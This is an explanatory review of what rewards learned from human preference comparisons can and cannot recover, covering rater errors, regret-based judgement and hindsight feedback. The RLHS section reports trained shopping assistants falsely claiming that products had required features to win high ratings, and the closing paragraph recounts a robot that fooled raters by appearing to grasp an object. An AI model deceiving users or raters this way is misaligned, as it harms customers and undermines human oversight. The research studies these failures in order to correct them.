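| A step back to the start, then quitting | 1 | −7.5 | −8.5 |

Both rewards rank the clips in the same order, so an error-free rater gives the same answers to all 55 possible comparisons under either one. These answers show that the penalty for quitting is larger than the penalty for two steps, so the penalty for one step must be less than 3. But walking is the better choice only if that penalty is less than 2, and comparing two-step clips cannot show whether it is.

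Three-step clips can distinguish A from B because they let a rater compare the complete walk with quitting followed by two steps of waiting. The rater will prefer the walk under A (−4.5 against −6) and quitting under B (−7.5 against −6).

Three-step clips have the same problem if the corridor is slightly longer. Suppose the walk takes four steps and quitting gives a reward of −8. Three steps of walking total −4.5 under A and −7.5 under B, so they beat quitting under both. The complete walk totals −6 under A and −10 under B, so walking is best under A and quitting is best under B. The same construction works for the 25-step clips used in Atari, with a walk of 26 steps, a reward of −52 for quitting, and a reward per step of −1.96 under A and −2.04 under B.

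In these corridors, an agent that wrongly walks loses less than the penalty for one step, but one that wrongly quits can lose far more. If the true penalty per step in the two-step version is 0.1, the penalty for the whole walk is 0.3, and an agent that quits loses 5.7 more than it had to. Both mistakes can be large when the walk is much longer than the clips. In a corridor of 100 steps where the penalty for quitting is 6, comparisons of two-step clips cannot distinguish a penalty of 0.05 per step from one of 2.5, although the penalty for the complete walk is 5 in one case and 250 in the other.

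The proof shows that such tasks exist, not that they are common. Knox and colleagues also generated 100 grid tasks at random and learned a reward for each from 3,000 synthetic comparisons of three-step clips. Learning by partial return led to a near-optimal policy in 91 of them.

### A gamble that longer clips do not solve

Knox and colleagues give a second proof, using a task with a random outcome. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that is equally likely to win or lose. A loss is always worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, the average is −0.5 and the agent should choose the safe option.

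Each clip of the gamble shows either a win or a loss. An error-free rater ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss last, whether the win is worth 11 or 9. Longer clips do not help, because each still shows only one outcome of the gamble. Skalse and colleagues likewise conclude that error-free comparisons are not enough when outcomes depend on chance, even if raters can compare clips of every length.

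### What raters' mistakes can add

If raters err more often on close calls, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, their error rate can distinguish A from B. In the corridor, two steps of walking beat quitting by 3 under A and by 1 under B, so the formula predicts that raters choose walking 95% of the time under A and 73% under B.

Suppose 20 raters compare these two clips. On average, about one chooses quitting under reward A and about five do under reward B. If we conclude A when at most two raters choose quitting, and B otherwise, we will be right about 93% of the time under either reward.

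Other kinds of mistakes do not help distinguish the two rewards. A rater who answers at random 10% of the time, and otherwise always picks the better clip, chooses walking 95% of the time under both. Very rare mistakes also help little. If raters were ten times as sensitive to differences in reward, they would choose quitting about once in 22,000 answers under B and practically never under A.

Knox and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested gambles in small grids, using 3,000 comparisons for each grid. In one setting, the gamble won 1,000 or lost 50, and the safe option was worth 50. Learning by partial return failed in all ten grids, whether the labels were error-free or included errors generated by the Bradley-Terry formula. That formula almost never produces errors when outcomes are so far apart. In another setting, where the gamble won 100 or lost 1,000, learning by partial return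 failed in all ten grids with error-free labels and succeeded in all ten with noisy ones. The outcomes there were also at least 50 apart, so the errors can hardly have revealed how large the gaps were, and the success may have depended on which solution training happened to reach.

Researchers usually write their formulas to allow for human error. Knox and colleagues call it "an undesirable crutch" for an algorithm to depend on errors of one precise form.

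### How far real label sets allow this

Measuring how often raters choose one clip over another requires many answers to the same question. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) reports that real preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses to a prompt. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) also found that most existing datasets have too few raters per item to estimate probabilities reliably, and used a language model to produce ten labels for each test item. Even with ten answers, an estimate of a true frequency of 73% has a typical error of 14 percentage points.

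When several people do label the same pair, developers often discard how many chose each answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes majority voting as the standard way to combine their answers. In the corridor, a majority of 20 raters would almost always choose walking under both A and B, so keeping only the majority answer would remove the only evidence that distinguishes A from B.

A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar comparisons. Knox and colleagues' human data contain 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs, or about 1.5 per pair. But their reward function had only six adjustable numbers, such as the penalty for a move and the value of a coin, so every answer involving a coin helped to estimate the coin's value. A large neural network can pool answers too, but it has to learn which comparisons are alike.

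Pooling also requires raters to err in the way the formula assumes. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, uses a more general formula:

$$\log\frac{P(1 \succ 2)}{P(2 \succ 1)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between the two options, and $\beta$ is how much attention raters give that difference. $\eta$ covers any tendency to choose one option for other reasons, such as its position on the screen. Bradley-Terry is the case where $\eta$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 1.

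Suppose reward A is correct, but raters give only a third of their usual attention when they compare walking with quitting. The difference of 3 then has the effect of a difference of 1, and raters choose walking 73% of the time, as the plain formula predicts for B. If attention were equally low for every pair, all the learned rewards would shrink by the same factor and the best policy would stay the same. But Xing proves that when attention varies from pair to pair, choice frequencies alone cannot separate reward from attention, whatever learning method is used.

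Uneven attention can cause a worse option to rank above a better one even when most raters choose the better option in every pair. In one of Xing's examples, raters choose the best of three options over each of the others 60% of the time, but choose the middle option over the worst 88% of the time. The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these answers put the middle option first. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that such a fit gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The learned reward can therefore depend on which comparisons the researchers collected.

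People differ in how sensitive they are to the same difference. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, in nearly 32,000 trials. Their $\beta$ ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive person to 2.70 for the most sensitive. If raters of clips differed as much, the least sensitive would choose walking 79% of the time under A, and the most sensitive would choose it 94% of the time under B. But judging angles is much simpler than judging behaviour, so the spread among raters of clips could be quite different.

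Xing analysed 15,001 votes comparing language models on the website Chatbot Arena and found that they departed only slightly from the Bradley-Terry model. Xing could reject the hypothesis that a single score per language model had produced the votes, but the best-fitting scores described them almost as well as the observed frequencies did. Pooling votes from different people and prompts may explain part of the misfit.

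Researchers can also measure the strength of a preference directly. In the experiment with the bars, people took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the two options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time therefore gave some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice gave almost none.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people how much they would pay to replace one language model response with another. In the corridor, the answer would be 3 under A and 1 under B, so one accurate answer would be enough to tell A from B. The five raters made more than 25,000 such judgements and reported that each took roughly 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This shows that the amounts were not just noise,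 although some advantage is expected when a model is trained on the quantity it has to predict.

### Adding a constant to every step

The second result of Knox and colleagues holds even if raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and answer without limit. Comparisons of equally long clips cannot reveal a constant added to every step, as in the grid where such a constant made the agent avoid its goal. In the corridor, different constants can produce three different best policies:

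| Reward | One step of walking | Quitting | Complete walk | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −6 | −4.5 | Walk to the end |
| A with 1 subtracted from every step | −2.5 | −7 | −7.5 | Quit |
| A with 2 added to every step | +0.5 | −4 | +1.5 | Walk back and forth forever |

Clips that include waiting can reveal the constant if waiting keeps its value of 0. Under A, quitting and then waiting is worth 3 less than two steps of walking, so raters would choose walking 95% of the time. After the subtraction, the difference is only 2, and they would choose walking 88% of the time.

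Knox and colleagues ran into this problem with human raters. Fifty people compared three-step clips of a delivery van that lost 1 for each ordinary move and gained 50 at its destination. In the first 1,437 comparisons, both clips in each pair had the same number of moves before the task ended, so the answers seemed to contain no information about whether an extra move was good or bad. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, the policy learned by partial return scored −12.7.

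They then added comparisons that included clips in which the task ended early, and the policy trained on all the data was near-optimal. Removing those clips made the policy much worse again. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used a similar remedy, adding 50 pairs with synthetic labels to each human dataset.

This remedy assumes that people place no value on the time after an episode ends. Knox and colleagues doubt that people always do this. For example, a van that finishes early might be free to make another delivery, and a rater might count that in its favour.

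Another common choice is to shift all the scores so that they average zero, but this can set the wrong constant. Suppose 90% of the recorded steps in the corridor are walking and 10% are quitting. The average reward under A is −1.95, so after the shift each walking step earns +0.45, and the best policy is to walk back and forth forever.

Christiano and colleagues used fixed-length episodes, which avoid the problem. They replaced the endings of episodes with penalties. When a simulated robot fell over, for instance, the episode continued and the robot lost reward.

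Tests can also miss the problem. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair in which the agent can either end the episode early or keep moving between two states. Each step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other. A learning method that wrongly makes all rewards negative will do well on the −1 task, because ending early is correct there, but will fail on the +1 task.

### One-step clips and the discount factor

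The third result concerns the discount factor, which determines how much a delayed reward counts. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait two steps for a reward of 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 3 × 0.9², or 2.43, so the agent should wait. With a factor of 0.5, it is worth only 0.75, so the agent should take the immediate reward.

A one-step clip contains only an immediate reward, so the discount factor does not affect its value. Raters prefer the step worth 3 to the step worth 1 equally often whether the factor is 0.9 or 0.5. Three-step clips can show the difference if raters discount the rewards inside them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they would choose the delayed reward of 3 over the immediate reward of 1 in 81% of comparisons with a factor of 0.9 and 44% with a factor of 0.5.

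Developers normally set the discount factor themselves, so they do not need to learn it from comparisons, but their choice may not match how raters value delay. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language models trained on human preferences learned from one-step clips, each a single response. If the response is the whole episode, the discount factor does not matter because nothing comes later. It matters when a developer uses the learned reward to train a model for long conversations.

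### What the raters must ignore

The corridor proof assumes that clips are shorter than the walk and that raters' mistakes do not depend on the size of the difference. Comparisons fail to reveal the constant only when the clips in each pair have the same number of steps before the episode ends, and they fail to reveal the discount factor only when clips last a single step.

But all three results assume that raters judge a clip only by the rewards inside it, as Christiano and colleagues told their Atari raters to do. In the corridor, a rater who also counted the final step after the clip ends would value the clip from the start to square 2 at −4.5 under A and −7.5 under B. Quitting is worth −6, so this rater would prefer walking under A and quitting under B, and two-step clips would be enough to tell A and B apart.

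## Do people judge a clip by what it shows or by where it leads?

Knox and colleagues illustrate this question with two short clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and ends up speeding towards the wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In the second, the car is already heading for a crash and escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the car has not yet lost any reward, while the scrape loses a little. They suspect that most people would prefer the second clip.

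### Regret

They propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how much the agent's actions in the clip lower the total reward it could still obtain. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that an agent can still collect from situation $s$, and let $R$ be the clip's partial return. If chance plays no part in the task, then

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{first}}) - \big(R + V^*(s_{\text{last}})\big)$$

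The first term is what the agent could have achieved from the start of the clip. The bracket is what it collected during the clip plus what it can still achieve afterwards. Regret is 0 if the agent plays perfectly, and every mistake increases it.

Suppose a crash costs 100, a scrape costs 5, and the car speeding towards the wall can no longer stop.

| Clip | Best possible from the start | Reward in the clip | Best possible from the end | Regret |
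|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The escape has zero regret because a scrape was the best outcome still available. Knox and colleagues predict choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, using negated regret in place of partial return.

A short clip can carry information about events long after it ends, if the rater foresees them. In chess, or in a race to reach a goal, every step before the end may earn the same reward. Any two equally long clips from the middle of the task then have the same partial return, but a rater who recognises progress can still rank them.

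Judging by regret also resolves the corridor example, in which two-step clips could not show whether walking or quitting was better. Under reward A, walking two steps from the start has a regret of 0 and quitting has a regret of 1.5. Under reward B, these numbers are reversed, so a rater who judges by regret gives opposite answers under the two rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies, even when the answers contain no errors.

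When outcomes depend on chance, regret compares the average result of each action with that of the best action, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the clip shows the ticket winning.

But foresight does not help if the clip leaves out something the rater needs to know, such as whether the robot has already cleaned the kitchen.

### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested the idea in their delivery van experiment, which used a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, which also ended the episode. It lost 1 for each ordinary move and 2 for each move on brick. A coin added 1 and a roadblock subtracted 1. The researchers designed the task so that bad driving was easy to recognise but the best route was usually hard to find.

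The researchers recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The instructions presented rewards as amounts of money, and raters drove the van on practice maps before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. They excluded 58 of the 143 recruits for poor scores on a test of the rules and another 35 for preferring a clip with a sheep collision to one without. The remaining 50 people made 1,812 comparisons. Partial return and regret ranked the clips differently in many of the pairs.

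The researchers then measured how well each formula predicted the answers, using the true rewards. A lower loss means better predictions.

| Formula | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Regret with a separate weight for each part | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither predicted them well. With the weight of the reward inside the clip set to 1, the best fit for the formula in the last row gave a weight of 0.94 to the best possible reward after the clip and −0.53 to the best possible reward from the clip's start. Partial return would give both a weight of 0, while regret would give them weights of 1 and −1. Raters cared about where a clip led almost as much as what it showed, but only partly allowed for how good the starting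 position was.

Learning by regret also led to better policies when there were few comparisons. With 18 to about 90 comparisons, it produced near-optimal driving more often than learning by partial return. With about 180 or more, both methods always produced near-optimal driving. On the first 1,437 comparisons alone, learning by regret scored 0.999, almost the same as the best policy, while learning by partial return had scored −12.7. Learning by regret can detect a constant added to the reward at every step, because the constant can change which actions are best and therefore the predicted choices.

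Regret is harder to compute because it depends on the best policy, which can change whenever the learned reward changes. To avoid solving the task again after every change, Knox and colleagues prepared policies for 70 randomly chosen reward functions and used the best of them to estimate $V^*$. This worked for a small grid and a simple reward, but they left larger tasks to future research.

The raters in this experiment were free to consider what would happen after a clip, whereas Christiano and colleagues told their Atari raters to judge only what they saw. But Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that the rewards learned in that earlier work also reflected anticipated rewards. This suggests that people look ahead even when the algorithm assumes they don't.

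### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most systems assume that people judge clips by partial return, whether or not they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues examined what these systems learn if raters judge by regret instead, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023).

Both formulas add up one number per step and compare the totals. If raters judge by regret, the number that the system learns for each step is therefore its negative regret, known in reinforcement learning as the *advantage*:

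$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the average total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The best action has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages.

The system then trains the policy as if these advantages were rewards. If the advantages are exact, the best policies are the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. This is because the highest possible total is 0, and the agent can reach it only by choosing a best action at every step.

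Training can even become easier, because the penalty comes as soon as the agent makes a mistake. The car loses reward when it turns towards the wall rather than when it crashes. In simulations on 100 small tasks, a standard algorithm learned faster when trained on advantages estimated from comparisons than when trained on the true reward.

Estimated advantages can cause problems if they are all too high or all too low. Under reward A in the corridor, a step forward has an advantage of 0, a step back −3 and quitting −1.5. The table shows what happens if the system adds a constant to these three numbers but leaves the advantage of waiting after the end at 0.

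| Constant added | Step forward | Step back | Quitting | Policy with the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | −1.5 | Walk to the end |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | Walk back and forth forever |
| −2 | −2 | −5 | −3.5 | Quit |

The step forward has the highest advantage in every row, so an agent that chose the action with the highest advantage would always walk to the end. The error matters only because the system treats advantages as rewards and adds them up.

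Knox and colleagues found the same pattern in small grids without chance outcomes. The agent avoids ending the task if it can gain learned reward by going round in a loop, and tries to end the task if every loop loses learned reward. They compared maximising total learned reward with choosing the action with the highest advantage in 1,080 runs. The results differed in only 75 runs, and the pattern correctly predicted the better method in 73 of those. Including clips that continue past the end of the task moved the highest advantage in each situation closer to 0, but not all the way.

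They suggest this may explain why learning by partial return works so well even though it describes human judgement poorly. But they warn against relying on it, because an arbitrary bias for or against ending the task is common.

The same reasoning applies to language models. Developers often train a model to give the highest-scoring response without considering later turns in the conversation. This looks short-sighted if the score is a reward, but not if it is an advantage, because the rater has already considered how the response will affect later turns. This training works only as far as raters can foresee those effects.

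### When a means becomes the goal

Confusing anticipated reward with reward can also be disastrous. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) consider raters who compare two possible next situations from the same starting point, based partly on what each is likely to lead to. The reward model gives each situation a single score, regardless of how the agent got there. Marklund et al. prove that, with unlimited data linking all the situations, the learned score equals the value $V^*$ plus a constant. The agent then collects a high score at every step it spends in a promising situation.

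The example has three situations. In the ordinary one, the agent gets no reward and has only a small chance, say 1 in 15, of moving on at each attempt. When it moves on, it reaches a preparatory situation, where it gets a reward of −1 per step and can stay or go on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward, say 20, and returns the agent to the ordinary situation.

| Situation | True reward | Learned score |
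|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Preparatory | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

An agent that repeatedly goes for the goal gets an average true reward of 1.1 per step but an average learned score of only 2.1, because it spends most of its time in the ordinary situation. Staying in the preparatory situation gets a learned score of 16.8 per step, so a policy trained on this score stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

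A reward model that had learned exact advantages would penalise staying, because the agent gives up the chance to reach the goal. An advantage subtracts the full value of the starting situation, but the delivery raters subtracted only part of it. If people judged single steps here with the weights from the delivery experiment, staying would score −1 + (0.94 − 0.53) × 16.8, or about 5.9. The cycle would average about 2.0, so the agent would still stay. This is only a rough illustration, because the weights come from three-step clips in a different task.

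Longer clips make the learned score a mixture of reward and value. But Marklund and colleagues show that even a small share of value can cause the failure in their example if the goal is sufficiently valuable and hard to revisit. They expect similar problems wherever the agent can easily stay in a promising situation that earns little true reward. The Pong and Breakout agents that dropped the ball to get another easy hit show a similar pattern, since hitting the ball is only a way to score points.

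### Changing how raters judge

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to get people to judge as the algorithm assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game:

- **Showing the numbers.** Raters saw the partial return or regret of each clip, with no instruction to use it. The three groups, including a control group that saw neither, had 39 to 43 people each.
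- **Training.** Raters learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it, with feedback on their choices. Each group had ten people. Another experiment of the same size trained people on the delivery game and then had them judge clips from a space game with different rewards.
- **Changing the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The partial return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people.

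The table shows how many answers matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence towards that rule.

| Method | Matched partial return | Matched regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then judging the space game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

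In all four control groups, which were not influenced toward either rule, more answers matched regret than partial return, so there was less room to improve the match with regret. Trained raters also agreed more with the regret rule. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), they rated it 6.3 on average, compared with 4.2 for partial return.

Showing raters the numbers had the most consistent effect, but it requires knowing the true reward, which a real system is supposed to learn. Training raters does not require knowing the new task's reward, but regret training did not carry over to the space game. Raters there found it harder to concentrate after regret training than after partial return training and were less confident in their calculations. The researchers suspect fatigue and suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition.

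Changing the question is much easier, but it had a clear effect only for partial return. In a version with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the question about decision-making lowered the match with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%. This difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance, since each group had only nine or ten people.

Better agreement with the assumed rule did not always produce better policies. Learning that assumed partial return often failed with answers from raters trained to judge by partial return, even though those answers fitted the formula well. It did better with answers from raters trained to judge by regret. One likely reason is that the randomly chosen clips contained too little information about the constant added to each step's reward. The regret answers may have avoided this problem because the system learned advantage values from them.

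### When raters cannot foresee what follows

Judging by regret requires raters to recognise good play. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely when people have little expertise, and their own raters had learned the rules and rewards before judging. In simulations, fitting a regret formula to labels based on partial return also worked worse than fitting a partial return formula to labels based on regret. Regret may therefore be the riskier assumption when raters do not follow it.

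Marklund and Van Roy show how a rater's false belief can lead a system to learn the wrong goal. Suppose a robot should reach a treasure quickly, and each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows the robot taking a step to the left edge of a grid, and another shows it taking two steps towards the treasure by an ordinary route. A rater who wrongly believes that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure, may prefer the first clip. If the learning system uses a correct model of the grid, without this shortcut, and is designed as if the rater shared that model, it will assign value to the left edge itself.

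They propose judging clips by *bootstrapped return* instead:

$$R + V(s_{\text{last}})$$

$V$ is the rater's estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong. The system learns this estimate and the reward together. In the treasure example, it can attribute the preference for the left edge to the rater's belief rather than to the rater's goal. In chess, it can learn that players want to capture the queen because doing so usually helps them win, not for its own sake. The agent can then work out for itself how best to reach the goal.

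In simulations, this method recovered the reward even when choices reflected false beliefs. It also works if people judge by partial return, since the estimate of later reward can then be zero. But the supporting theorem assumes that raters can compare clips of every length and that their expectations about the future are consistent. Confused or constantly changing expectations would violate the second assumption, and they are most likely on tasks the raters do not understand.

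## Advice rated before its results are known

People can judge a short clip by its results only if they can foresee them. This is especially hard with advice, because its value depends on what happens after someone acts on it, and the adviser influences what that person expects. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Princeton University studied this with a shopping assistant. Customers rated it at the end of the conversation, before they knew whether the product met their needs.

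### The shopping experiment

In each scenario, a customer wants the cheapest product with a feature they need, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop offers three products. The assistant has a description of each, but the description sometimes omits the feature. The customer cannot see the feature, and sometimes cannot see the price, so they have to ask.

The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small language models. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy, if anything, and chose the shop with the more satisfactory service. The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each assistant, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. They tested the trained assistants on 1,200 other scenarios.

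They measured the customer's satisfaction, rated from 1 to 5 and rescaled so that the highest rating counts as 1, and the true utility of the customer's decision, from −1 to 1. Utility is −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and positive for buying a suitable product, with the highest value for the cheapest suitable one.

Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered true utility. Llama-2-7B trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had the worst result. Its average satisfaction was 0.97, but its average utility was −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of the customers must have bought something unsuitable.

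In one conversation, the customer asked for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two of the three televisions had it, at $1,860 and $1,438. The description of the third, at $1,010, did not specify the resolution. The assistant correctly named the two 8K models but then recommended the $1,010 one, claiming that it also had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such claims were, using the same trained models. The researchers took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and varied only what the assistant knew about the required feature. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed the product had the feature.

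| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The description does not specify it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common in this test, so when the assistant claimed that the feature was present, the claim matched the description 73% of the time before training but only 39% afterwards.

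The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products to estimate what it treated as true. They concluded that training had weakened the link between the model's claims and its knowledge more than it had damaged the knowledge itself.

### Why immediate ratings reward false claims

A customer who rates the assistant before seeing the product has to forecast how the purchase will turn out. The forecast depends on what the assistant has said, so the assistant can get a better rating by making the customer too optimistic.

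Let $U(s)$ be the utility the customer can expect if the facts about the products are $s$, given what the customer will do after the conversation. In simplified form, Liang and colleagues compare two averages:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}[U(s)]$$

The first average takes its facts from $b$, the rater's beliefs after the conversation, while the second takes them from $w$, a source the conversation does not affect. The assistant's words still influence the second average through the customer's decision, as they should, because good advice leads to better decisions.

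Suppose a customer values a cheap television with 8K resolution at 1, an expensive one with 8K at 0.7 and any television without 8K at −1. The cheap television has a 20% chance of having 8K. One assistant says the cheap television has 8K, while another recommends the expensive one.

| Advice | Value the customer expects | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| "The cheap one has 8K" | 1 | −0.6 |
| "Buy the expensive one" | 0.7 | 0.7 |

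A customer who believes both assistants prefers the first. If the customer learns what each television can do before choosing, they prefer the second assistant 80% of the time.

This failure differs from the overoptimisation of language models on an imperfect reward model, because a reward model that predicted the customers' ratings perfectly would still reward the false claim. Collecting additional immediate ratings of the current policy would not correct the failure either, because customers would keep approving of the claim.

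### Rating after a simulated purchase

One remedy is *hindsight feedback*, a judgement given after the rater has seen what followed. Waiting for real results can be slow, and letting people act on bad advice can harm them. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the results, in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS):

1. The customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy.
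2. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.
3. The customer sees this outcome and then gives feedback.

Customers with *partial hindsight* learn only about the product they bought, while those with *oracle hindsight* get the full information. The table shows the partial-hindsight results for Llama-2-7B, which the researchers trained both with PPO and with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

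| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated outcomes | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Simulated outcomes raised the average utility from negative to positive, though it stayed far below 1. The last row used the smaller Llama-2-7B instead of the 70-billion-parameter model to simulate outcomes. Its simulations were less accurate, but most of the benefit remained.

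Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes do not depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to influence them. This holds only if the conversation is kept out of the simulator's input. The mistakes can still cause harm. If the simulator usually assumed that an unspecified feature was present, for example, the assistant could learn to recommend products with vague descriptions.

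The researchers repeated the experiment with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. A customer might care about how fresh a Japanese restaurant's fish is, or whether a data science course offers a certificate. As in the shop, the description could list a feature as present, list it as absent or leave it unspecified. Simulated outcomes improved true utility here too.

Training also affected performance on other tasks. On HaluEval, a test of whether a model recognises made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's question-answering accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback. When the model was trained with simulated outcomes instead, its accuracy was 58%.

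### What human customers thought

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people test two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios, choosing questions from a menu and reading answers the assistant had generated beforehand. They rated the service, learned whether the product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

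| | Immediate feedback | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings were almost the same, so nobody could tell from them which assistant was misleading people. The ratings had no significant correlation with true utility for the assistant trained on immediate feedback, but they did for the other assistant.

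This is stronger evidence than the simulations, because real people made the decisions and gave the ratings. But the purchases were imaginary, and people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. The participants also only tested the assistants, while a language model provided all the feedback used in training.

### When the rater never sees the alternatives

Partial hindsight can still reward misleading advice. In one scenario, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, and the description of a third, at $584, did not include this detail. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said the $584 model had adjustable racks. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said the $950 model was the only suitable one, so the customer bought it and paid $180 more than necessary.

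The $950 dishwasher did have adjustable racks, so the customer had no reason to complain after learning about it. To have a reason, the customer would also have needed to learn about the $770 model, as oracle hindsight allows. A rater may therefore need to see both what happened after the advice and what would have happened after a different choice.

### How much hindsight is enough

Liang and colleagues prove a theorem about raters who see what happens for $N$ steps after an interaction. The probability that such a rater prefers the first of two interactions lies within the range

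$$\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta R \pm m_N)\big), \qquad m_N = \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the function in the Bradley-Terry formula, and $\beta$ is how sensitive the rater is to differences in reward. $\Delta R$ is the difference between the two interactions' eventual total rewards. Each step's reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The margin $m_N$ is the most that rewards after the last visible step could change $\Delta R$.

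As the rater sees more of what follows, their choice probabilities get closer to those of a rater who sees everything. Ordinary feedback is the case $N = 0$.

Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is 1 and the first interaction is better by 1 in total. A rater who saw everything would choose it 73% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem gives these ranges:

| Steps of hindsight | Margin | Possible probability of choosing the better interaction |
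|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | Almost 0% to almost 100% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 11% to 98% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 72% to 74% |

The margin shrinks only because later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, it takes about 760 steps to reach the same precision as 50 steps in the table. Judging advice whose effects matter for years therefore takes much more hindsight than judging a purchase the buyer can check on delivery.

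The theorem also assumes that raters add up the discounted rewards they see and make errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It does not model a rater who forecasts later rewards, as the raters in the delivery van experiment seemed to do, or an assistant that distorts those forecasts. The wide range at $N = 0$ therefore means only that the theorem guarantees almost nothing about ordinary feedback, which need not be bad.

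The theorem covers only the rewards that the rater does not see because the hindsight ends too soon, so it also does not limit the harm from wrong simulations. The argument for simulated outcomes is instead that the assistant cannot influence them.

### Raters who see only part of what happens

A rater can also miss something that has already happened. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Raters watched through one camera, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this without giving raters any information about the future, by adding thick white lines to the scene to help them judge depth.

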